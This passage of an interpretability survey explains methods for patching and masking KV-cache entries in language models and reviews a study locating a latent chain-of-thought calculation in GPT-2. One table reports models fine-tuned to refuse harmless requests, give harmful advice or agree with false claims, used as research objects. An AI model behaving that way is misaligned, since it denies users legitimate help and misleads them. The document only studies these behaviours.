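| Replacement | What later layers receive |
|---|---|
| Zeros | neither fact, in a state that may never occur normally |
| Random noise | neither fact, plus meaningless content |
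| Average over many additions | "addition" and a blurred total |
| State from 2 + 9 | "addition" and a total of 11 |

The choice between zeros and averages doesn't always matter. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the two on the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school mathematics problems. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros lowered performance on these problems by 41 percent, and replacing them with averages lowered it by 36 percent, a difference within the spread between samples. Li and Subramani also reached the same conclusions with averages as with zeros.

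Noise can be far more destructive than a real state that differs from the original by a similar amount. *Close Enough is Nowhere Near* (2026) describes a test in which cached keys in a 28-layer model were replaced either with noisy versions or with the most similar keys the model had produced on other passages. Both kinds of replacement had the same average similarity to the originals. Noise in a single layer did as much damage as noise in all 28. With real keys, performance began to decline only after about eight layers had been replaced, and it reached zero only when all 28 had been. A researcher using noise would have concluded that the model depends completely on the exact keys in one layer.

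Even when the location is right, the corruption can cause much of the measured damage. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) studied 32 heads that a model uses to compare shapes in two images. Blocking their attention from the second image to the first lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points. But in about half of the cases, blocking also pushed the length of the residual-stream vector outside its normal range, and in the other cases accuracy dropped by only 3 points. Zhang therefore kept the total attention constant and either spread it evenly over the first image or shuffled it. Accuracy then fell by 17 to 18 points, and slightly more in the cases that stayed within the normal range. Applying any of these treatments to random or attention-matched heads lowered accuracy by at most 4 points. The heads do carry the comparison, but the blocking experiment alone would have been poor evidence for it.

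Using a real state from a similar problem, which Ding and colleagues call matched corruption, avoids many of these difficulties. They replace part of the recipient's cache with the corresponding part from a randomly chosen problem with the same template and range of numbers, then check whether the model still prefers the recipient's answer. In the example, they would insert the state from 2 + 9 and check whether the model still prefers 13. They also corrupt other parts of the cache for comparison, much as Huang removed random heads.

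They describe this test as less unnatural than using zeros but conservative, because two arithmetic problems share a lot of structure. If a component carried only the fact that the problem is an addition, substituting its state from 2 + 9 would change nothing, whereas zeros might destroy the answer. A small effect therefore doesn't show that the model can do without the component. A large effect is more informative because it must come from something that differs between the two problems.

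Matched corruption can still exaggerate a component's effect, because the inserted state may push the model towards 11 and lower the probability of 13 more than removing the component would. If 11 gains the most probability, the component probably passes on the total, but if the gain is spread over many answers, the damage is more general. A random problem may also happen to have the same total, such as 5 + 8, and then the corruption does nothing, so the result needs to be an average over many problems.

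### Which control tests which explanation

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that would support the rival |
|---|---|---|
| The code changes the wrong part of the model | copy a run's own state back, and check that only the chosen head changes | the output or another head changes |
| The patch passes on general context | same-computation source | the effect is as large |
| The patch passes on the answer | same-answer source | the effect is as large |
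| The patch works only for particular words | source with the same rule but different words | the effect disappears |
| Any disturbance of this size would do | random vector of the same size | the effect is as large |
| Any heads would do as much damage | many random sets of heads | the selected set falls within their range |
| The damage depends only on depth or on the amount of attention | layer-matched and attention-matched heads | the selected set falls within their range |
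| The heads matter for every task | a second task the model can do, or another task's circuit | the damage is similar |
| The metric has no room to fall | log-probability instead of accuracy | damage appears that accuracy did not register |
| The damage comes from an unnatural state | matched corruption, or redistributed attention | the damage disappears |

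## Intervening on cached keys and values

Researchers can patch KV cache entries like any other component, but they also have to choose which span of tokens and which layers to patch, and whether to patch the keys, the values or both.

### Why the cache is a separate place to intervene

The cache holds only information that was already in the residual stream at earlier positions, but patching the current token does not change the entries for earlier tokens. For example, replacing the residual stream at the final "to" of the apple sentence leaves the keys and values at "Mary" unchanged and available to every later token.

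A change to the current token can also fade quickly. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) pushed the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B towards a different persona at each generated token, in layer 24 or 28. By the next token, the state had moved back by almost exactly the same amount. This is unsurprising because each new token starts from a fresh vector, and a push in layer 28 reaches later tokens only through the cache entries of the layers above it and the choice of words.

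Studies of rounding errors compare cached and recomputed runs more directly. Most models run on 16-bit numbers, and rounding makes a sum depend slightly on the order of its terms. A model that uses its cache adds numbers in a different order from one that recomputes everything, so the same prompt can lead to different text. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared the two procedures on school mathematics problems in three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two texts differed in all 31,500 pairs of runs. With 32-bit numbers, no token differed on the 600 problems checked per model.

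Chodavarapu and Xu then copied hidden states from the run with a cache into the run without one. If the current hidden states carried the difference, this should have brought the two runs' output probabilities closer together. Copying the states of all layers at once moved the probabilities further apart, by 2.6 to 5.3 percent on average, and they concluded that the cache carries the difference. This is weak evidence, because they patched only one generation step. A run without a cache recomputes all its states at the next step, which erases the patch unless it has already changed a word.

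Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, intervened on the cache of a 14-billion-parameter model that writes three separate lines of reasoning before merging them. Lorup stopped the model at the start of the merged part and built a second cache by feeding in the same tokens all at once. The two caches led to different text on 166 of 200 science questions, although accuracy differed by only one percentage point. With 32-bit numbers, the text was the same on all 200.

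Lorup then swapped the keys and values of all 48 layers in both directions. In all 24 divergent cases chosen for this test, the text followed the transplanted cache rather than the run that received it. On a later version of the model, Lorup picked 48 questions without knowing which would diverge. The text diverged on 43 of them and followed the cache every time.

This outcome was almost guaranteed, because both runs continued with the same next token and so differed only in their caches. The experiment confirms that the cache holds whatever made the runs diverge, but finding out where requires replacing parts of it. It also shows that researchers should build the source and recipient caches the same way, since otherwise rounding alone may change the answer.

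### How to patch a cache

A cache patch has four steps:

1. **Align the positions.** The source and recipient prompts need the same number of tokens, with corresponding words in the same places. Some researchers use only names and numbers that are single tokens, and others trim the longer prompt.
2. **Choose the segment and the layers.** The segment might be the whole prompt, one line or a single token.
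3. **Choose keys, values or both**, and overwrite those entries with the source's. All other entries stay as they were.
4. **Continue generating** from the recipient's own text and measure the output.

The model picks the first token of its answer while processing the last token of the prompt. To affect that first token, researchers must patch the cache before the model processes the last prompt token.

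Alignment matters more for keys than for values. GPT-2 small adds position information to the residual stream, but Llama, Qwen and many other recent models use rotary position encoding. They divide each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$, one pair contributes

$$(R_{i\theta}\, q) \cdot (R_{j\theta}\, k) = q \cdot R_{(j-i)\theta}\, k$$

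to the attention score, where $R_\alpha$ is a rotation by the angle $\alpha$ and $\theta$ is the angle per position. The score therefore depends on the distance between the tokens. Suppose a researcher copies a key from position 10 to position 12. A query at position 20 will treat the token as 10 places away when it is only 8 places away, unless the researcher rotates the key by two more steps. Values need no such correction because the model doesn't rotate them.

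### Hiding entries instead of replacing them

Researchers can also leave the cache unchanged and stop later tokens from attending to part of it. They set the attention scores for the chosen positions to minus infinity, so softmax gives those positions a weight of zero and the other weights grow to sum to one. If they instead set the keys and values to zero, each zeroed key gets a score of 0, which can be higher than the scores of real keys, so later tokens may put much of their attention on an empty entry.

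Masking a segment tests whether the model needs to read it directly. It doesn't remove information from the segment that is already in other tokens' cached keys and values, because the model computed those while the segment was visible. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters in three models, using lists of facts followed by updates. In one example, the list says that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and an update then names a different creator. The researchers hid the old record of who created the character and asked who had employed the creator according to the earlier records.

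With the record hidden, Qwen3-4B still answered 74 percent of such questions correctly. Recomputing all the later entries with the record hidden and the positions unchanged lowered its accuracy to 33 percent. Across the three models, recomputing lowered accuracy by 20 to 41 percentage points. Instead deleting the hidden entries and rotating the later keys to close the gap changed accuracy by about one point at most. So the later entries contained information from the hidden record, and a small effect from masking a segment doesn't show that the model can do without that segment's information.

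The same limit applies to replacing a segment. If a researcher replaces the entries at "Mary" but leaves those at later words, the later entries may still contain information from the original "Mary".

The size of the hidden segment also affects the result. In another of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, one record gives a duration of 12 hours, and a later record changes the number to 18 with an instruction to use the earlier unit. Hiding the whole first record shifted all eight models further toward the new number, but six of them gave fewer complete answers because they got the unit wrong or didn't stop writing. When the researchers hid only the old number, every model answered all 60 questions correctly.

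### Why key and value effects don't add up

Because a head's attention weights depend on the keys but not on the values, it is tempting to replace the keys to test where a head looks and the values to test what it finds there. Here is one head with two cached positions and a fixed query, so that only the keys determine the weights:

| Keys from | Values from | Attention weights | Values | Output |
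|---|---|---|---|---|
| recipient | recipient | (0.9, 0.1) | (10, 0) | 9 |
| source | recipient | (0.1, 0.9) | (10, 0) | 1 |
| recipient | source | (0.9, 0.1) | (2, 6) | 2.4 |
| source | source | (0.1, 0.9) | (2, 6) | 5.6 |

The source's keys alone lower the output by 8 and its values alone by 6.6, but both together lower it by only 3.4. If $A$ and $V$ are the recipient's weights and values, and $\Delta A$ and $\Delta V$ are the differences between source and recipient, the full change is

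$$\Delta A \cdot V + A \cdot \Delta V + \Delta A \cdot \Delta V = -8 - 6.6 + 11.2 = -3.4$$

The last term appears only when both the keys and the values change. A researcher who left it out could report that the keys account for 235 percent of the effect and the values for 194 percent. Replacing only the keys also leaves the output further from the source's 5.6 than no patch does.

The last term multiplies two differences, so it nearly vanishes when both are small. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) studies such a case. Qwen3-4B answers 17 when asked to pick an integer from 1 to 30. When Huang and Liu changed the activation of one neuron in layer 29 just before the answer, the model answered 15. Both answers start with the token "1", and the edit ends before the model processes that token and outputs the second digit. The text up to that point is the same in both runs, so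 the edit can affect the second digit only through the cache.

This neuron acts after layer 29 has computed its keys and values, so the edit can change cache entries only in layers 30 to 35, and only at the position just before the answer. Huang and Liu exchanged these entries between the edited and unedited runs and measured the logit difference between 7 and 5. The difference was 0.390 without the edit and −0.030 with it.

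| Entries exchanged | Share of the shift |
|---|---|
| keys and values, layers 30–35 | 100% |
| keys and values, layers 32–33 | about 68% |
| values only, layers 32–33 | about 54% |
| keys only, layers 32–33 | about 14% |

In this case the shares for keys and values do add up to the joint effect. The values account for most of it, but Huang and Liu caution that this doesn't separate the effect of where heads attend from the effect of the information they retrieve. Changing a value in layer 32 changes that layer's output, which changes the queries in layer 33 and therefore where its heads attend.

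The study also shows why counting changed answers can mislead. Inserting the edited entries of layers 32 and 33 into the unedited run lowered the logit difference to 0.104, so the answer was still 17. Inserting the unedited entries into the edited run raised the difference to 0.257 and changed the answer back to 17. The two shifts were almost equal in size, but only the second changed the answer, because the edited run started much closer to zero. Huang and Liu chose this prompt because the edit changed its answer. On a second prompt, the edit lowered the logit difference from 10.9 to 10.6, and the answer stayed at 17.

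### When replacing only the values makes things worse

When the source and recipient caches differ a lot, replacing one half of the entries can do more harm than replacing neither half. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found this in *ATTUNER* while trying to make models faster. Programs built on language models often load the same documents repeatedly, so computing each document's cache once and joining the caches when needed saves time. But each document's entries then contain no information from the documents before it, which makes the model's answers less accurate.

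The researchers tried to repair the joined cache in Qwen3-4B with parts of a normal run, in which the model processes all the documents together. The table shows the KL divergence from the normal run's output, averaged over 32 examples from each of two benchmarks, so lower is better:

| Taken from the normal run | MuSiQue (questions about several documents) | BigCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|
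| nothing | 0.848 | 0.122 |
| values | 13.56 | 8.42 |
| attention weights | 0.106 | 0.009 |
| keys and values | 0 | 0 |

Putting in the "right" values made the output far worse, but restoring the right attention weights while keeping the joined cache's values removed about 90 percent of the error. On the full set of MuSiQue questions, restoring the weights raised the share of exactly correct answers from 34.8 to 47.9 percent, about the same as in a normal run.

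Chen and colleagues warn against concluding from this result that the values don't matter. It shows only that the normal run's values disrupt the model when everything else comes from the joined cache. The last row supports their warning, because the same values don't disrupt the model when the matching keys come with them.

The attention weights that gave the good result came from the normal run's queries as well as its keys, so that result doesn't show that the keys alone are responsible either. Replacing only the keys gave benefits that varied by benchmark. Key-only and value-only patches are therefore easiest to interpret when the researcher also reports the joint patch and their separate effects roughly add up to its effect.

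### Finding the segment that matters

Some models answer questions better when meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, separates the question from the answer. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found in *Reading Between the Dots* that filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54 to about 72 percent on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" They wanted to know whether the model stores part of the calculation in the cache entries for the dots.

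One experiment used 500 pairs of questions with the same number to add but different facts, and copied only the cached keys and values for 100 dots from one question (the source) to the other. The patch typically raised the source's answer from the 96th most likely output to the 11th, and in 13 percent of pairs the model gave that answer. The method also worked on systems of equations, where the model has to calculate the intermediate value instead of recalling it. Over 409 pairs, the source's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15, but the model gave that answer only 6 percent of the time.

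The dots therefore carry information about the specific problem, but they usually aren't enough to change the answer. The recipient's question is still in the cache, where the model can attend to it.

A third task was to add two facts, such as two atomic numbers. Brauer and colleagues converted the residual stream at each dot into scores for words and found 12 positions where the first number often scored highest. Copying the entries at these positions moved the source's answer up by 65 ranks, compared with 70 for the whole row of filler. Copying the other 41 positions moved it by 12 ranks. This comparison is better evidence than the large jump in rank, because it shows that the effect depends on which filler positions are replaced.

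Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, narrowed the location to a single token and used masking to find out what its entries do. Their prompts list four values, such as a = 14, b = 18, c = 20 and d = 11, then give an operation, such as a = b + 1, and ask for a, which in this case is 19. The source prompt has the same four values but the operation a = c + 1, and the researchers copied only the entries for the operation line.

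After this patch, Llama-3.1-8B answered 21 on 64 percent of the problems, compared with 1 percent without it. The copied entries might contain the number 20 or 21, or they might direct the model to the line "c = 20". When Wu and Shomali masked that line, the model stopped answering 21. So the operation line mainly works as an address, which is stored in the entries for the name after the equals sign (b in a = b + 1), in layers 12 to 15 of 32.

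The same entries also contain the value of b, although the model rarely uses it. Wu and Shomali masked all four value lines and copied in the entries for the operation line from a prompt where b was 22, so the model could answer 23 only by using the copied entries. It did so on 12 percent of the problems. They then trained a small add-on that changes how the model processes the question and the answer but cannot affect the cache entries before them, which raised the rate to between 47 and 51 percent. Copying only the entries for the name worked just as well, and copying those for any other token had no effect.

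The value can be recovered from this token's entries, but the original model mostly gets it from the line where it was first stated. A researcher who tested only the trained model would miss this and conclude that the token carries the value. Wu and Shomali also acknowledge that the add-on might be doing a new computation on the entries instead of just reading the value from them.

### How long and in which layers the prompt matters

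Once a model has started its answer, it may no longer need parts of the prompt's cache. In *Probing the Prompt KV Cache*, Bannihatti Kumar, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the prompt's entries in a chosen layer and all layers above it, either with zeros or with entries from a blank prompt. The blank prompt had the usual chat formatting, but with the letter "a" repeated in place of the user's question. They varied the lowest layer replaced and the number of tokens the model had written before the replacement.

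Qwen3-4B normally solved 90 percent of the school mathematics problems. When the researchers replaced the cached entries from layer 30 upwards before the model had written anything, it solved 88 percent with the blank prompt's entries and 48 percent with zeros. When they replaced the entries from layer 27 upwards, accuracy with zeros was 1 percent. Accuracy reached 87 percent with the blank prompt's entries if the model had written 25 tokens first, but it had to write about 170 to reach that level with zeros. The blank prompt's entries also worked better than zeros in the other three models and on programming tasks.

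The blank prompt shows that the top layers need some kind of normal cache entries, but hardly any of the question's content. A researcher who used only zeros would wrongly conclude that they need the content. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues didn't test which part of the formatting matters. Their result also doesn't mean that the model can do without the question, because the layers below still have the real entries and pass information upwards. When the researchers replaced the entries in most of the layers at the start, the model failed with both zeros and the blank prompt's entries.

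In the lower layers, the result depended on which entries were inserted. Some experiments on programming problems used entries from prompts for other problems. If the other problem came from a different family, such as sorting instead of searching, the model had to write more of its answer before the replacement to reach the same accuracy.

Sun and colleagues also compared groups of layers, but looked at the style of the text. They took the cache from a run in which Llama-3.1-8B spoke as an anxious programming student and inserted it into a run in which it spoke as a terse nurse. The table shows how many of the student's typical expressions, such as "um", appeared per 100 words, and the share of words in the text that were distinct:

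| Layers replaced | Typical expressions per 100 words | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0 | – |
| 9–20 | 15.5 | 77% |
| 21–31 | 10.5 | 39% |
| all | 24.8 | 65% |

Replacing the middle layers changed the persona and kept the text varied, whereas replacing the late layers or all layers made the text repetitive. In all three cases, the values in the replaced layers closely resembled those from the student's run, so we can't predict a patch's effect on the text by checking that it changed the cache as intended.

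Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. The inserted cache included entries for words the student persona had already written, so the model may have continued that text without taking on the persona. To test this, Sun and colleagues computed both caches from the same words and changed only the persona instructions. The internal state still shifted towards the student, with a similar pattern across layers. They measured this shift in layer 28, not in the text. The whole study used one pair of personas and 10 samples per condition.

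### Caches from another version of the model

The source and recipient can also be two versions of a model processing the same prompt. The positions then line up, and the patch tests whether further training changed how the model processes the prompt or how it writes the answer. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks. They let the original model answer using the fine-tuned model's cache, and vice versa.

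| Trained behaviour | Original model with the fine-tuned cache | Fine-tuned model with the original cache |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering in German, or refusing harmless requests | mostly appears | mostly disappears |
| Giving harmful advice, or agreeing with false claims | appears to a substantial degree | mostly disappears, sometimes only when more of the cache is replaced |
| Extracting data into a fixed format, or parsing sentences | mostly doesn't appear | mostly remains, unless the answer's cache is replaced too |

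The fine-tuned model kept the skills in the last row when it used the original model's prompt cache, so these skills depend mainly on the changed weights during generation. If Loos and Eberle had tested only the first direction, the failures in that row might have meant that the original model couldn't use another model's cache.

Replacing the cache one token at a time showed that a few positions accounted for most of the change in the output probabilities. Many of these positions were in the system prompt or the chat formatting, which were identical in all the training examples. The last token of the prompt was especially important for harmful advice. A researcher who replaced the cache for every prompt token except the last would have underestimated how much of this behaviour the cache can transfer.

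These results come from a light form of fine-tuning with a low learning rate. With a higher rate, or when Loos and Eberle trained all the weights, the fine-tuned model depended less on its own cache. In one of the three models, 24 of the 32 attention layers store a fixed-size summary of the text instead of keys and values for each token. Researchers can copy the whole summary, but they can't separate out the part for one stretch of text.

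## A grid of cache interventions on an arithmetic task

Most cache experiments vary one or two choices, such as which stretch of text to test or whether to test keys or values. Ding and colleagues varied six in the Suffix Cache Interchange Test (SCIT), published in August 2026, to find out which part of a model's internal state carries a calculation that the model never writes down.

### Reasoning without words

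Language models solve multi-step problems more reliably when they write out the intermediate steps, which is called chain-of-thought. In latent chain-of-thought, the model keeps these steps in its hidden states instead. Normally, a model converts its last hidden state into a word, then uses that word's vector as its next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that feeds the hidden state straight back in as the next input. Each state fed back is called a "continuous thought". After a fixed number of these thoughts, the model switches back to words and gives its answer.

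It is difficult to teach a model what to put in its thoughts because there is no text to imitate. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained one model in two roles. As a teacher, the model learns from written-out steps. As a student, it produces six thoughts instead, and training pulls its internal state just before the answer towards the teacher's state at the same point. GPT-2 small then solved 43.7 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 44.1 percent when it wrote out its reasoning and 19.1 percent when it answered immediately.

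*SIM-CoT*, by Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), gives each thought its own training signal. During training, a second network generates each step of the solution from the matching thought alone, and the researchers discard this network afterwards. In GPT-2, the signal raised Coconut's accuracy from 36.6 to 44.8 percent but CODI's only from 42.0 to 42.6 percent.

Each thought takes up a position in the sequence, so every layer stores a key and a value for it, as it does for a word. The final answer could therefore depend on the latest hidden state, the cached entries for the thoughts, or the cached entries for the question.

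Interventions on whole thoughts can't separate these possibilities. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one thought at a time to zero and counted how often the answer changed. On school mathematics, several models changed 10 to 20 percent or more of their answers, and some thoughts mattered much more than others. On common-sense questions, the rate mostly stayed below 10 percent. But zeroing a thought changes both the keys and values at its position and every later thought, so the experiment shows which steps matter but not which object passes the information on.

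In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a three-layer CODI model to multiply two numbers and add 1, then multiply the result by a third number and add 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. When they corrupted the second number, restoring the residual stream at the marker before the latent thoughts repaired every answer, and restoring it at the first thought repaired about 80 percent. When they corrupted the third number, restoring the thoughts repaired no answers, but restoring the position just before the answer repaired all of them. So the thoughts carried the intermediate result, and the third number went directly from the question to the answer.

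### Seven red balls and eight blue ones

SCIT starts from a problem, called the recipient, such as "Alice has 7 red balls and 8 blue balls. She gives away 2 red balls. How many balls does she have now?" She has 5 red and 8 blue balls left, so the answer is 13.

The source problem has the same 8 blue balls but leaves 11 red ones (for example, Alice starts with 13 and gives away 2), so its answer is 19. Ding and colleagues run the model on both problems up to the same thought, copy part of the source's state into the recipient run, and let that run continue. If the copied part carries the calculation, the model should answer 19.

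Since 19 is also the source's own answer, a successful patch might have copied the finished answer, the 11 red balls, or something else that differs between the two problems. The choice of source therefore matters as much as the choice of component. The grid varies the following:

- **Segment.** The patch covers the entries for the thoughts (the latent tail), the entries for the question, or the whole cache. It can also cover only the last few thoughts, or only some layers.
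- **Keys or values.** The patch copies the keys, the values or both.
- **Hidden state.** The patch copies the cache alone, the current hidden state alone, or both.
- **Source semantics.** The source shares all of the required calculation, only its answer, only some of its numbers, or nothing.
- **Output.** The model either chooses from a fixed list of answers or writes its answer freely.
- **Matched corruption.** Entries from a random problem of the same kind replace the recipient's own, to test whether the model needs them.

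The choices of segment, component and hidden state give 19 patches for each source and group of layers. Ding and colleagues don't report every combination for their main models.

These models are two versions of GPT-2 small that use six thoughts. CODI-GPT2 uses the CODI method, and Sim-CoT-GPT2 is the researchers' reproduction of SIM-CoT, not the released model. Each problem comes in three wordings, about balls, books and coins. The main tests used 240 pairs of ball problems for CODI-GPT2 and 120 pairs for every other combination of model and wording.

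### When a patch counts as a success

The main measure is target win, the share of pairs in which the expected answer gets the highest probability among a short list of candidates. The list normally has four numbers: the recipient's answer (13), the counterfactual answer (19), the answer to the problem that supplied the 11 red balls, and a random control. Random guessing would score about 0.25.

Target win records only which answer comes first, so Ding and colleagues also measure how far the patch moves the model from one answer towards the other:

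$$\Delta = \big[\log P(19) - \log P(13)\big]_{\text{patched}} - \big[\log P(19) - \log P(13)\big]_{\text{clean}}$$

Suppose the log-probabilities of 19 and 13 are −10 and −1 in the clean run, and −2 and −8 after the patch. The difference goes from −9 to 6, so the margin is 15.

Before they call something a carrier, they apply these thresholds:

| Question | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Can the model do the task at all? | at least 0.80 of its answers are right without a patch |
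| Does the patch transfer the counterfactual answer? | target win of at least 0.80 |
| Does a rival segment transfer it too? | target win of at most 0.25 for the rival |
| Does the model also write the answer freely? | the written answers agree with the scores |
| Does the recipient need this segment? | matched corruption lowers the recipient's target win by at least 0.50, and corrupting other parts does much less damage |

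If several segments pass, the smallest one counts as the carrier. Replacing the whole cache only shows how much transfer is possible. Ding and colleagues chose the cutoffs as reporting rules and did not derive them from the data. For the main results, most scores are far from them.

### Which layers, and does the hidden state do the work?

The main scan of CODI-GPT2 copies the values for the thoughts from the source, together with the current hidden state. This table shows the target win for 19, with the range over the three wordings:

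| Layers whose values come from the source | Patch after thought 5 | Patch after thought 6 |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1.000 | 0.996–1.000 |
| 8–11 (the "late" layers) | 1.000 | 0.996–1.000 |
| 8–9 | 0.992–1.000 | 0.875–0.908 |
| 10–11 | 0.492–0.567 | 0.017–0.029 |
| 0–7 | 0.400–0.492 | 0.000–0.008 |

After the sixth thought, layers 8 and 9 account for nearly all of the effect. Neither the first eight layers nor the last two are sufficient on their own. Patching all layers at once would have shown that the values matter, but not in which layers.

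The column for the fifth thought looks quite different. Values from layers 0 to 7 transfer the answer in nearly half of the pairs, and on its own this result would suggest that the early layers carry much of the calculation. An obvious suspect is the hidden state, which every patch in the table copied too. Ding and colleagues therefore repeated the patches without it, here averaged over the three wordings:

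| Patch | After thought 5 | After thought 6 |
|---|---|---|
| hidden state only | 0.246 | 0.000 |
| values in layers 0–7 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| values in layers 0–7, with hidden state | 0.465 | 0.006 |
| values in layers 8–11 | 0.469 | 0.998 |
| values in layers 8–11, with hidden state | 1.000 | 0.998 |

If the hidden state is not copied too, the early layers' score after the fifth thought falls from 0.465 to 0.002, so the early values are not enough by themselves. The late values alone score only 0.469 at this point, so they are not enough either. This is probably because the model has yet to produce its sixth thought. If it produces that thought from the recipient's own hidden state, the thought will contain information about the recipient's problem, which interferes with the copied values.

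After the sixth thought, the hidden state makes almost no difference. The late values score 0.998 with or without it, and layers 8 and 9 score 0.887 either way. Copying the hidden state alone moves the log-probability margin by 0.003, while copying the cached keys and values for the thoughts moves it by 31.9. The objection that the main scan measured the hidden state therefore applies to the fifth thought but not the sixth. Ding and colleagues likewise treat the sixth as the clearest test and say that the source's hidden state is mainly needed one step earlier. Their conclusion that the values, rather than the hidden state, carry the calculation should be limited to the point when all the thoughts are complete.

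The researchers give no figure for replacing only the question's cache entries in CODI-GPT2, although one is required under their rule for rival segments. Replacing all the entries for the thoughts gives a target win of 1.000, as does replacing the whole cache. Because replacing the thoughts has this effect even with the recipient's question still in the cache, replacing only the question's entries would probably give a low figure. The rivals they measured in this model are other layers, the keys and the hidden state.

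### Keys or values?

A patch that replaces both keys and values can't show which of them matters. For the ball problems, Ding and colleagues replaced the entries for the thoughts after the sixth one, without copying the hidden state:

| Copied from the source | Target win | Shift in the score of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| keys | 0.000 | 0.8 |
| values | 1.000 | 16.4 |
| keys and values | 1.000 | 16.4 |

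It is enough to patch in the source's values without its keys. If the researchers had patched only the keys, they might have concluded that the cache plays no part in the calculation.

The mixed states are artificial because an unpatched model never combines one problem's keys with another problem's values. In Qwen3-4B, such a combination wrecked the output when Chen and colleagues tried to repair a cache with values from a normal run. Ding and colleagues reply that they use these patches to test sufficiency and don't treat them as examples of normal operation. They also run patches that copy keys and values together, which keeps each entry intact. Their results support them here, since the shifts from patching keys and values separately add up to 17.2, close to the joint shift of 16.4, so keys and values interact little.

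The failed key patch is weaker evidence than it seems. The source and recipient have the same wording, with numbers in the same places, so the keys that direct attention to the right thought may be nearly identical in both runs. Exchanging them would then have no effect, however much the model depends on them. Ding and colleagues say that keys are not sufficient on their own, without claiming that they are irrelevant.

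### How many thoughts and how many heads?

The researchers tested whether the copied values work because the last thought contains the finished result. They replaced the keys and values for only the last few thoughts, along with the hidden state. In CODI-GPT2, replacing only the last one gave a target win of 0.203, while replacing three or more gave at least 0.984. The last thought is therefore not enough on its own, and a patch restricted to it would have missed most of the effect.

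Ding and colleagues call the carrier a "trajectory" because it spans several positions. The experiment doesn't show that the thoughts hold successive steps of the calculation, although the word suggests a sequence. Several copies of one piece of information might give the same result, since the recipient's remaining copies could outweigh a single replaced one. The carrier's location also differs from the one Liang and Pan found. In their model, the answer depended on the early thoughts, and restoring the later ones didn't repair any answers.

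The effect also needs several attention heads. Ding and colleagues ranked the 48 heads in the four late layers of GPT-2 by how much they contribute. After the sixth thought, copying only the top head's values gave a target win of 0.023, close to the 0.020 from eight random heads, so testing one head at a time would have found almost nothing. Copying the values of the top five heads gave 0.824, and the top eight gave 0.968. These results rule out both a single decisive head and an effect spread evenly over all 48.

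### What does the source have to share?

So far, every source has matched the counterfactual problem exactly. A natural conclusion would be that the values contain the number 19, or the 11 red balls that are left. Ding and colleagues tested these ideas with sources that share only some of the numbers. The examples below are illustrations, and the scores are for late values and the hidden state after the sixth thought in CODI-GPT2:

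| Source | Example | Target win for 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 13 red, 8 blue, gives away 2 red | 0.988–1.000 |
| Exact, in another wording | 13 science books, 8 history books, lends out 2 science books | 0.992–1.000 |
| Same answer only | 9 red, 13 blue, gives away 3 red | 0.400–0.450 |
| Same red balls left, same blue balls, different start | 15 red, 8 blue, gives away 4 red | 0.308–0.367 |
| Same red balls left, different blue balls | 13 red, 5 blue, gives away 2 red | 0.100–0.175 |
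| Random problem | any | 0.350–0.467 |

The values work in any of the three wordings, so they don't depend on the word "balls". Sources that share only the answer do no better than random ones, which is evidence that the values don't hold the answer in a form any problem can use. Sources that share only the number of red balls left do even worse, so sharing that number isn't enough either.

With a random problem as the source, the model chose 19 in up to 47 percent of pairs because the scoring limited it to a list of four or five numbers. When the model could write its own answer, random sources led to 19 in at most 5 percent of cases, compared with at least 97 percent for exact sources. In samples of written answers, about 84 percent of those with random sources weren't on the list, so the scoring had apparently forced the model to pick a number it would not otherwise have written. A researcher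 who compared a control's score of 0.40 with the nominal chance level of 0.25 might wrongly have inferred partial transfer.

Ding and colleagues reply that the gap between exact sources and controls matters more than the distance from chance. The gap remained large when they extended the list to about 12 or 13 answers. Their tests with written answers include random sources and sources with a different start, but not sources that share only the answer.

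The result for the source with a different start is the most puzzling. Like the exact source, it leaves 11 red balls, has 8 blue ones and gives 19, so the patch should work if the copied values held any of these three numbers in a reusable form. But the model wrote 19 in fewer than 2 percent of cases. Ding and colleagues conclude that the values are "context-bound", meaning that they transfer the answer only when the source matches the whole calculation.

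These controls don't exclude a simpler explanation. The thoughts might store the total before Alice gives anything away, and the model might then subtract the number of balls given away, which it reads from the recipient's question. With the exact source, this gives 21 − 2 = 19. With the different start, the total is 23, so the model would answer 21, which isn't on the list. This explanation requires the number of balls given away to be the same in the exact source and the recipient.

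Liang and Pan found this division of labour in their CODI model, where the last number in the question went directly to the answer. It would also explain why probes on CODI-GPT2's values recovered the numbers in the question well but the intermediate result and the answer only partly. The written answers could show whether the values carry a reusable number that the researchers didn't test. With a different start, about 87 percent of the sampled answers were not on the list, and if most of those equal the predicted number, the values do carry one. In Li, Tan and colleagues' work on GPT-2, a location that seemed to hold the final answer similarly turned out to hold one of its inputs.

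### Does the model need these values?

All the patches so far test sufficiency. To test necessity, Ding and colleagues used matched corruption and checked whether 13 was still the model's first choice. The table shows the results for CODI-GPT2 over 360 problems:

| Part replaced | 13 still wins, after thought 5 | 13 still wins, after thought 6 |
|---|---|---|
| values, layers 8–11 | 0.767 | 0.211 |
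| values, layers 8–9 | 0.906 | 0.319 |
| values, layers 10–11 | 1.000 | 0.986 |
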